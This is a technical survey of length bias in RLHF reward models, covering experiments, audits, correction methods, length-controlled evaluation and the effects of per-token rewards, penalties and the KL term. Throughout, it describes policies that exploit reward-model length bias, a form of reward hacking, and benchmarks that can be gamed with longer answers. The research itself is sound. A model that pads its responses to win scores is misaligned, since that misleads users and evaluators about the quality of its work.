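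Lengthening a response, however carefully, also adds some content or repetition. Longer responses also tend to contain more formatting, which can affect scores separately from length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers as well as characters.

### The evidence from 2023

Before 2023, researchers had often noticed that RLHF made responses longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues studied the effect directly on three datasets, starting from models with 7 billion parameters. WebGPT contains questions with long answers and human judgments of those answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both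 the good and the bad responses.

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. Any gain that remained could not come from a shift to longer outputs. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L was a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models acting as simulated annotators then compared the outputs with those of the starting model.

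| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain from longer outputs | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 98% figure for WebGPT should be treated with some caution because few outputs after PPO were as short as the original ones, leaving little to compare within each length bin. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and longer outputs still accounted for 85% of the reward gain. Stack's share may be lower partly because its outputs were already close to the length limit.

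The length-only reward reproduced most of the measured improvement. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators could explain some of this, but probably not all. On WebGPT, training on the length-only reward produced shorter answers than picking the longest of eight samples (118 tokens on average, compared with 141) but a higher win rate (56%, compared with 48%), as the last row of the table shows. Rewarding length during training evidently changed the content of the responses. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to fill the space with description. Without that penalty, the length-only win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

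They then tried to stop the growth. Four of their interventions changed PPO:

- tripling the KL penalty;
- replacing overlong samples with others from the batch;
- subtracting a length penalty from the score;
- normalizing the scores.

These changes usually made outputs shorter than ordinary PPO did, but in every run that trained successfully, outputs were still longer than the starting model's. On WebGPT, for example, the successful runs averaged 120 to 128 tokens, up from 100. Reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. Training with the length penalty succeeded only on RLCD, where outputs averaged 72 tokens, up from 59.

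Changing the reward model had a larger but inconsistent effect. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this lowered the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even with balanced data. On Stack, it fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO then produced outputs averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. This was the only case in which PPO did not increase length. These outputs beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

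Another intervention trained the reward model to score a response to the given prompt higher than a randomly chosen response to a different prompt. This reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy in any of the three settings, but outputs still grew to 139, 256 and 112 tokens. Dropping about half of the training pairs, including those easiest for the reward model, reduced accuracy in all three settings and did not prevent the growth either.

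*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) plotted scores against lengths for 4,000 outputs from a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The reward model, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, gave clearly higher scores to longer outputs. The plot pools outputs from different prompts, so it can't separate length bias from differences between prompts. The paper treats length as a confounder. Annotators may favor long responses, and length may also correlate with features they have good reason to value, so a reward model can use length to fit their choices without learning those features.

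### What audits found in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent audit shows that length bias has reversed direction in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and had a language model write a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a verbose right answer (477 words) to each problem.

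The first two numeric columns below give the share of problems where the right answer outscored the wrong one. The pooled column gives a rank correlation across responses in RewardBench2, a standard test set for reward models. The last two columns give the average correlation among 64 responses to the same prompt. One of them uses prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer | Pooled, RewardBench2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
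|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

DeBERTa favors longer answers on every measure. When right and wrong answers are about equally long, its scores distinguish them no better than chance, and padding the right answer raises its accuracy to 84%. The developers of the four newer models curated their data to remove a preference for length, and padding makes all four less accurate, AllenAI's by 25 points. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection.

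For AllenAI's model, the pooled measure shows a moderate length bonus, the padding test shows a severe penalty, and the within-prompt correlations are close to zero. These results are compatible because the pooled figure includes differences between prompts, the padding test uses answers nearly three times as long as the originals, and the within-prompt figures use whatever lengths a small Llama model happened to produce. Someone planning to train a model on AllenAI's scores should give most weight to the within-prompt figures for the starting model. The padding test indicates what could happen if training pushed responses to lengths that the starting model rarely produces.

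### How the main corrections work

Some methods correct for length bias by training separate scores for length and quality. Shen, Zheng and colleagues used a product of experts, which multiplies the outputs of two models to predict each human choice. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the other had 560 million. They added random noise to the smaller model's inputs so that it could learn little besides length. After training, they used only the main model in PPO, and its scores varied much less with length.

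A later method, ODIN, separates quality from length within one network that has two output layers. One layer is trained to produce a score that correlates with length, and the other to produce a quality score that correlates with length as little as possible. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality score.

ODIN measures this relation with an ordinary correlation, which captures only the linear part. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. They alternate this with training the reward model to compare responses well while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, sometimes dipping slightly. If the bias has this shape, a fixed penalty per token is wrong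 for long responses, because the total penalty keeps growing after the length bonus has stopped.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the uncorrected reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where the longer response had won and 56.9% of the other pairs. ODIN narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 78.6% and 59.5%, and curve fitting narrowed it further, to 73.6% and 65.7%. Curve fitting barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of eight responses. Those chosen with the uncorrected model averaged 148 tokens and had a length-adjusted win rate of 68.3% against the starting model's answers. With curve fitting, the average length fell to 125 tokens and the adjusted win rate rose to 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for ODIN.

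Causal regularization is stricter and aims to make the whole distribution of scores the same at every length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into length bins and adds a penalty for differences between the bins' score distributions. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, which can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. If long responses really are better, however, it also penalizes the reward model for scoring them higher. A second version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so long responses can score higher overall when they win more often. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both versions gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Wang and colleagues note that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient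 for a score to be unaffected by length.

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues avoid length differences by comparing the same response under different prompts. Suppose a response has 200 words. It should score higher with its original prompt than with the same prompt plus "use at most 100 words", and higher still with "use at most 300 words". Because the response is the same in each comparison, a general bonus for long text cancels out. The reward model has to relate the response's length to the request to get these comparisons right. Cai and colleagues add such comparisons to the ordinary data, and report better reward models than ODIN's and shorter, better responses from the language models they trained.

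All of these methods retrain the reward model. Fein and colleagues edit a finished one using a probe, which is a direction in its internal activations. They take the activations at the last token of each response, average them for verbose answers and for concise answers, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They then remove the part of each activation h that lies along it:

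h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If the final layer computes the score as w · h, the correction changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). It therefore removes a bonus when w · p is positive and a penalty when it is negative, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which bias the reward model has. In the padding test, AllenAI's accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy on concise answers, so with the bias removed it could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

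Fein and colleagues also tested the probe on best-of-64 selection, where the reward model picks one of 64 responses to the same prompt. Averaged over the five reward models, the size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The accuracy of the selected GSM8K responses rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Corrections that made something else worse

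Fein and colleagues built a probe from GSM8K answers to reduce the correlation between reward and length, then applied it to RewardBench2, whose prompts are far more varied. The pooled correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI's model. The formula above explains the increase. On GSM8K, AllenAI's model penalized verbosity, so removing the probe's direction raised the scores of verbose responses. On RewardBench2, longer responses already scored higher, and the correction raised their scores further.

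Fein and colleagues regard this as the intended effect on a reward model that had penalized long answers too heavily. That is reasonable if the penalty found on GSM8K also applies to other kinds of prompts. But the model's accuracy on RewardBench2 also fell, from 79.8% to 77.9%. In the AlpacaEval test, which used a probe built from AlpacaEval responses, the corrected model's within-prompt correlation moved closer to zero. Yet the responses it picked won only 46.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the uncorrected model's picks. For the other four reward models, the corrected picks won more than half.

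*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a method that failed in a different way. It estimates the typical score at each length from a batch of scored responses and subtracts it. When Fein and colleagues tested it on the same five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four newer models ended up favoring shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length effect than before. On GSM8K, the method created a bonus for length, and AllenAI's accuracy in picking answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

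A correction that successfully reduces length can also change other behavior. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, subtracting λ points from the score for every 100 tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The penalty caused these shifts, since training without it left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had started.

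They call this reward bias substitution, and the size of the side effect follows from the training objective. If β is the strength of the KL penalty, subtracting a small charge c per token changes the average of any other feature by approximately

−(c / β) × Cov(feature, length),

where the covariance is among the trained model's own responses to a prompt. Expressions of doubt take up words, so responses that hedge tend to be longer. A length penalty then removes hedging along with padding. The fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause as well, since shorter answers leave less room to work something out, but this alone would not explain why confidence rose.

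The covariance in the formula depends on the model being trained, so a fixed test set can't reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four starting models for which the reward model, the correction and all the test data are identical. Training succeeds with the first, succeeds with a side effect with the second, replaces one bias with another in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. No score computed from that test data could distinguish the four cases, even with access to the true quality of every response.

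Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward-model bias and found that none reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve measured an improvement in the language model's outputs but did not track other features that might have shifted. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-N selection with at least two different starting models, recording length, confidence and sycophancy before and after. They include sycophancy because it too can vary with length. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Their own length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

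### When longer answers are better

People often have good reason to want a longer answer, but many of these methods aim for a score unrelated to length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request for a simple explanation, where detail helps, with a question about what gives garlic its spice, where one sentence may be enough. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that the right correlation between score and length is exactly zero.

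Bu and colleagues train separate length and quality scores as ODIN does, then add the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt. They tested this on WebGPT with a 7-billion-parameter model. They label pairs "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" based on the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so the labels are only a rough guide to what each question required.

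| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Balancing and ODIN removed the correlation with length but lowered accuracy, whereas the prompt-dependent weight removed it and raised accuracy by a point. The model with the prompt-dependent weight also has the correlation closest to zero, although it is the only corrected model that uses length deliberately. A length bonus on some prompts and a penalty on others can cancel in the overall correlation, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that a reward model ignores length.

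After PPO, responses averaged 261 tokens with the uncorrected reward model and 228 with the prompt-dependent one. GPT-4o, as judge, chose the prompt-dependent model's responses in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected model's in 28%, with the rest tied. ODIN's responses averaged 206 tokens and lost narrowly to the uncorrected model's, 28% to 31%. Responses from the model trained with balanced data averaged 125 tokens and lost 45% to 25%. Some of that loss could be due to GPT-4o's bias toward longer responses.

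Agreement with people about the effect of a change in length is a better target than zero effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures this agreement for several features of a response. For each feature, the researchers collected human judgments on 100 pairs that differed mainly in that feature, then counted how often the reward model disagreed with the majority. By this standard, a higher score for a longer answer is an error only if people would have chosen the shorter one. However, this method requires new human judgments, and the people who make them may also be swayed by length.

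A reward-based length incentive needs correcting only if the reward model is biased, because a reward model that accurately reflects a demand for detail also creates one.

### Length-controlled evaluation

The judges that compare finished models can have the same length bias as reward models. In the original AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system, developers could raise their win rate just by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical adjustment for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) summarizes, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the system and the difference in length between the two answers. It then predicts the judge's choices with the length difference set to zero and averages them into an adjusted win rate.

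Suppose that, for a typical instruction, the regression attributes 0.2 to the system's general quality and 0.6 to its longer answers. The predicted win rate is σ(0.2 + 0.6) = 69% with the length term and σ(0.2) = 55% without it. Removing the length term raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

That improvement supports using the adjusted rate to rank whole systems. It is weaker evidence about individual prompts, because the regression estimates the length effect across the entire test set. Fein and colleagues make this criticism and compare the problem to the failure of pooled calibration within prompts. The adjustment can also remove a real advantage. If one system wins because it includes a necessary 50-word step, the regression may attribute part of the win to the extra length.

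Developers can still influence a model's length-controlled win rate by changing the length of its responses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length given to a single model, and the model's rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper's solution is to state the desired length in each test instruction, so that the judge doesn't have to infer how long a response the user wanted.

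## Rewards and penalties on every token

A reward model or an automatic checker scores a response once, when it is complete. Training programs can also add a reward or penalty for each token, as explicit length penalties and some rewards computed from probabilities do. The total then depends on how many tokens the response contains, so even a tiny amount per token can create an unintended length incentive. The KL penalty also applies to every token, but its effect on length is more complicated.

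### Why the sign matters

At every step, the model can produce EOS and end the episode, or produce another token. Suppose each token earns a small reward a, whatever its content. A response of n tokens then earns a × n, so the model gets more reward from longer responses if a is positive and from shorter ones if a is negative. This is why Mittal and colleagues' models learned to stop early when the reward was the log-probability of the response, which gives every token zero or less.

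In the constant-p model, a reward of a per token pushes the stop logit by

−a × (L − 1)

on average, where L = 1/p is the mean length. With a = 0.01, the push is −0.99 when responses average 100 tokens and about −10 when they average 1,000. A positive token reward therefore lengthens responses faster the longer they already are. A penalty of the same size weakens as it works, and at a mean length of 10 its push is only 0.09. Clipping and normalized advantages slow the growth caused by a positive reward, but often only the length limit stops it.

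### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, ran into this problem while looking for a way to do reinforcement learning with demonstrations alone. They fine-tuned a base model on example responses, then used the two models to define a reward:

reward = log(probability under the fine-tuned model / probability under the base model).

A response scores highly if fine-tuning made it more probable. PPO then trains the fine-tuned model further in the same direction, without human comparisons. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reward is too. One version of the method rewarded each token with its own log ratio.

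With that version, the model wrote longer and longer responses and its performance deteriorated. Zhang and colleagues found that almost every token received a non-negative reward, whether or not it improved the response, and that the reward for EOS did not stand out from the rest. The first finding is unsurprising given how the reward is defined. When PPO begins, the fine-tuned model itself writes the responses. At each position, the average log ratio over its own next-token choices is the KL divergence between the two models, which can't be negative. An additional token therefore receives a reward of zero or more on average, at any point in the response.

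To fix this, they assigned the sum of the log ratios to EOS (or to the last token of a truncated response) and zero to every other token. The runaway growth ended and training became stable. They conclude that the model no longer had an incentive to write overly long responses.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the fix did not change any response's total reward. If 100 tokens got 0.05 each before, EOS now gets 5. The PPO runs used γ = 1, so both versions give every policy the same expected return and have the same optimum. The reward-based length incentive therefore remains, but the fix changes how quickly the update acts on it. With these settings, PPO relies mostly on rewards within the next few dozen tokens, and a reward 100 tokens away counts directly at only 0.6% of its size. Rewards on every token thus immediately reinforce continuing, while a reward at EOS reaches early tokens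 mainly through the value model's predictions.

Their benchmark results suggest that some of the length incentive remained. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PPO with the reward at EOS raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 14.3% to 23.5%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. Longer answers would produce this pattern. A more reliable fix is to change the total reward, as Hou and colleagues did with their correction for extra items.

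### Training against the EOS token alone

Training can also lengthen responses without any reward. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) worked with three models that describe images. Training on short captions had taught these models to stop after about ten words, although the language models inside them could write at length. For each caption a model generated, they lowered the probability of the final EOS token and left the other tokens out of the loss, so the training gave no signal about what the extra text should contain.

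The table gives results on FineCapEval, a set of 1,000 images with detailed captions. The detail score measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a caption match those in human captions, and GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers also tested the original models with EOS blocked during generation.

| | BLIP-2 (OPT) | BLIP-2 (T5) | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
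| Mean length, original | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Mean length, EOS blocked | 35.8 | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| Mean length, trained against EOS | 28.7 | 34.1 | 21.1 |
| Detail score, original | 38.9 | 37.3 | 39.8 |
| Detail score, EOS blocked | 46.7 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| Detail score, trained against EOS | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.1 |
| Coherence, original | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.59 |
| Coherence, EOS blocked | 2.05 | 1.33 | 1.89 |
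| Coherence, trained against EOS | 2.87 | 3.27 | 3.25 |

Training made the captions more detailed and 2.1 to 3.6 times as long, with little loss of coherence. Blocking EOS made them about as long but much less coherent, so the trained models had learned more than just to stop later. The longer captions also described more things that were not in the image.

In the constant-p model, this procedure pushes the stop logit down by 1 − p per caption. The push never reaches zero, so the method has no natural end point. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva stopped training when captions reached 60 tokens, the most their graphics card could hold, and found that higher learning rates made the models degenerate. The effect depends on changing only EOS, because a plain policy gradient that gave every caption the same negative reward would put no average pressure on length.

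### Linear length penalties

A developer who wants shorter responses can subtract a fixed charge c for each token:

total reward = R − c × n,

where R is the reward for the content and n is the number of tokens. Unlike the penalty for a missing EOS, this charge applies to finished responses too. Continuing is worthwhile only while the expected gain in R exceeds the cost of the extra tokens.

Suppose a model has drafted an answer that is right with probability 0.70, and 100 more tokens of checking would raise the probability to 0.72. A right answer gets a reward of 1.

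| Charge per token | Expected total if it stops | Expected total after 100 more tokens | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.72 − 0.01 = 0.71 | Continue |
| 0.0005 | 0.70 | 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 | Stop |

Stopping and continuing break even at a penalty of 0.0002 per token. The tokens already written don't affect the comparison, because their penalty applies either way. The comparison uses the gain from the best continuation, not from the next token alone, because the first 500 tokens of a proof may leave the chance of a right answer unchanged and still be necessary for the rest.

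The penalty therefore reduces accuracy first on long, difficult problems. If an immediate guess is right 10% of the time and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would raise that to 80%, reasoning earns more reward on average only if c is below 0.00035. A penalty of 0.0005 per token makes guessing the better policy, even though the same penalty might remove only padding on an easy problem that takes 200 tokens. If the model can't solve a problem, the best policy under any penalty is to stop immediately. This saves computation, though a user might have wanted the partial work.

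GRPO complicates the choice of c because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to an easy problem are all right and have 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens. Their rewards differ only in the length penalty, and after the division their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These values are the same whether c is 0.0001 or 0.0000001, so even a very small c has as much effect as a large one on problems where the model always succeeds or always fails. When some answers are right and others wrong, correctness accounts for most of the standard deviation, and a small penalty has little influence.

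### When penalties save tokens

In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a mild linear length penalty with GRPO. They first trained each model on mathematics problems without a penalty, then continued training with a penalty of 0.1 × length / 4,096, or about 0.000024 per token. A right answer earned 0.9 and correct formatting earned 0.1, so 100 more tokens would increase the expected reward if they raised the chance of a right answer by 0.3 percentage points. The table gives accuracy and mean length on MATH-500.

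| Model | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.4%, 1,977 tokens | 68.2%, 686 tokens | 71.4%, 496 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2%, 1,109 tokens | 70.0%, 672 tokens | 71.2%, 405 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6%, 5,770 tokens | 77.2%, 1,929 tokens | 80.4%, 1,105 tokens |

The penalty removed 28% to 43% of the tokens that remained after ordinary GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose by one to three points, but this may be noise, since the benchmark has only 500 problems. Most of the total reduction in length came before the penalty was applied, during training with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains why such a small penalty still had such a large effect, because by then the models were solving many problems on every attempt.

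Zhang and colleagues also tried penalizing right and wrong answers differently. Wrong answers get the linear penalty, so that the model doesn't waste tokens on problems beyond its ability. Right answers get a flat penalty of 0.3 if they exceed a length threshold set by an instruction in the prompt, and no penalty otherwise. Both right and wrong answers became shorter.

Another way to protect difficult problems is to reward brevity only on easy ones. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a length term only to right answers, and only on problems where the model's accuracy is above a threshold. The shorter a right answer is relative to the average right answer in its group, the higher its reward. The length term also lets GRPO learn from some samples that would otherwise contribute nothing to training. For more than half of the problems in the training set,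 all eight sampled answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a correctness reward alone gave them zero advantage.

Mu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Its responses averaged 6,057 tokens across four mathematics benchmarks. Further training with a limit of 8,192 tokens reduced this by only 6%, and adding the length reward brought the reduction to 26%, with accuracy close to the original. They reported the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that lost at most one point on a validation set, so the small accuracy loss is partly a result of that selection. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the length reward shortened responses by only 20% and led to a larger accuracy loss, from 62.8% to 60.8% on average. Accuracy fell most on MATH-500, from 87.3% to 83.6%, where responses also shrank the most.

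The evidence for open-ended conversation is more mixed. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using GRPO and a learned reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 7.68 to 7.29 out of 10. It lowered the AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 from 16.1% to 12.5%, but the length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 15.1% to 16.2%. Some of the harm could therefore come from judges who prefer longer answers, and the MT-Bench result is based on only 40 questions. Still, there is no way to check that a shorter piece of advice is complete comparable to checking that a shorter mathematical answer is correct.

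### The same penalty at two checkpoints

Even a penalty of reasonable size can fail if the model has not yet learned a short way to succeed. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this most clearly in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained small transformers from scratch to multiply 15 numbers, each +1 or −1. In the training data, 10% of answers gave all 15 running products, 10% skipped about half of them, and 80% gave only the final result. The long answers are easy to learn because each step is a single multiplication. The medium ones take more training. The short ones are so hard to learn that the models were guessing and were right half the time.

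Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning at two points, after 5,000 and after 50,000 steps of ordinary training. With a reward for correctness alone, both models learned the task. The early one wrote almost nothing but long answers, and the late one wrote a mixture of long and medium ones, although it could have used the medium ones every time. They repeated the experiment with the reward

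1 if correct − 0.4 × length / 15.

This produced an accurate model that used fewer tokens when training started from the late checkpoint, but training from the early checkpoint failed. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the early model had not yet learned the medium answers.

The table compares expected rewards, assuming that a model always answers correctly if it has learned the answer's format and guesses otherwise. The token counts include only tokens before EOS.

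| Answer | Tokens | Expected reward, early checkpoint | Expected reward, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Short | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

At the late checkpoint, the medium answer is clearly the best choice. At the early one, the long answer still earns more on average than guessing, but the penalty cut its lead from 0.50 to 0.13. Long answers now have to be right at least 87% of the time to beat guessing. Most samples were guesses, and a lucky guess earned 0.97, more than any long answer could. Training probably failed because the noise from these guesses hid the long answer's small advantage.

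Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object to per-token penalties on similar grounds in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a penalty can create strong local optima where the model ends its response early instead of solving the problem. Suppose a model's long attempts at some problem are right 20% of the time and incur 0.3 in penalties, while its guesses are right 5% of the time and incur almost none. Training favours the guesses, because the rewards depend on the model's current success rate, not the rate it could reach. The model then rarely makes a long attempt, so it never gets the practice that would have raised its success rate to 80%. This is a good reason to train without a penalty first. Fatemi and colleagues also point out that problems need responses of different lengths, so no single value of c suits all of them.

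### Discounting instead of charging

Discounting is the other standard way to favour shorter episodes. If the final reward is R and the response has n tokens, the first token's return is roughly γⁿ × R, compared with R − c × n under a per-token penalty of c. Each extra token therefore lowers the return in proportion to R rather than by a fixed amount. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which removes discounting.

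In the earlier example, where 100 more tokens raise the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.72, a discount and a per-token charge behave alike. With γ = 0.9999, continuing is worth 0.713, so the model should go on. With γ = 0.9995, continuing is worth 0.685, so it should stop. The two methods can lead to different choices on a harder problem, such as one where 100 more tokens would raise the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.03. With a charge of 0.0005 per token, continuing is worth −0.02 and stopping is worth 0.01, so the model should stop. With γ = 0.9995, continuing is worth 0.0285, nearly three times as much as stopping. A discount reduces the expected reward by a percentage, so even a small chance of success is still worth more than giving up with no reward.

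Fatemi and colleagues therefore regard discounting as less harmful than a penalty, and they suggest that it avoids the misleading local optima. That is too generous, because discounting can still favor a quick guess that has a fair chance of success. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is worth 0.25. With γ = 0.999, a solution that takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time is worth only 0.11. Fatemi and colleagues do acknowledge that discounting shortens the horizon over which a model can benefit from reasoning. They recommend instead adjusting the setting that controls how PPO passes the final reward back to earlier tokens.

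Discounting also shrinks negative rewards as the response gets longer. If a wrong answer earns −1, as in *DAPO*, then with γ = 0.9995 it is worth −0.95 after 100 tokens and −0.37 after 2,000. A model that is likely to answer wrongly can therefore increase its return by writing more tokens, whereas a linear length penalty lowers the return with every extra token.

### The KL penalty as a charge per token

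The KL penalty also adds up over a response. At each token, the program charges

β × log(probability under the model / probability under the reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the tokens the model samples, this is β times the KL divergence at that position, which is never negative. Researchers measure the divergence in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. With β = 0.05 and an average of 0.01 nats per token, the charge is 0.0005 per token, as large as the bigger penalty in the example above. A 400-token response would lose 0.2 points.

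It is tempting to conclude that the KL penalty favours brevity, but the exact optimum shows otherwise. When training maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(R / β).

If every response has the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so the optimum is the reference model, with the same distribution of lengths. A long response incurs no penalty if the model assigns its tokens the same probabilities as the reference does. Stopping sooner than the reference does incurs a penalty, because it changes those probabilities. In the constant-p model with a mean reference length of 100 tokens, halving the mean length produces a KL divergence from the reference of 0.20 nats per response, and doubling it produces 0.31.

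The penalty therefore pulls output length towards the reference model's, whether the outputs are longer or shorter. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty usually reduced the growth in length because the reference model's outputs were short. If those outputs had been long and rambling, a stronger penalty would have helped keep them that way during training.

The formula also predicts how far a token reward can move length before the KL penalty balances it. Suppose a response of n tokens earns a × n and nothing else. In the constant-p model, if p₀ is the reference's stop probability, the optimal policy satisfies

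1 − p = (1 − p₀) × exp(a / β).

With β = 0.05 and a reference length of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Reward per token | Mean length at the optimum |
|---|---|
| −0.0005 | 50 |
| −0.0001 | 83 |
| 0 | 100 |
| +0.0001 | 125 |
| +0.0004 | 488 |
| +0.0005 | about 20,000 |

When the reward exceeds about 0.000503 per token, no finite length is optimal. The KL penalty can offset a positive per-token reward only up to roughly β × p₀, and above that, responses grow until something else stops them. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues' token-level reward led to runaway length even with a strong KL penalty (β of 0.2 or 0.5). At β = 0.2 and a reference length of 100 tokens, the threshold is 0.002 per token, and the gap between a fine-tuned model and its base model could easily give a larger reward than that.

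### A collapse on unsolvable problems

An experiment by Fatemi and colleagues seems to contradict this account. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it could never solve. Every response earned zero reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term remained in the loss. By the argument above, the model should have stayed at the reference. Instead, its minimum response length fell sharply, and they report that it converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. The same model normally writes about 14,000 tokens on competition problems that it gets wrong.

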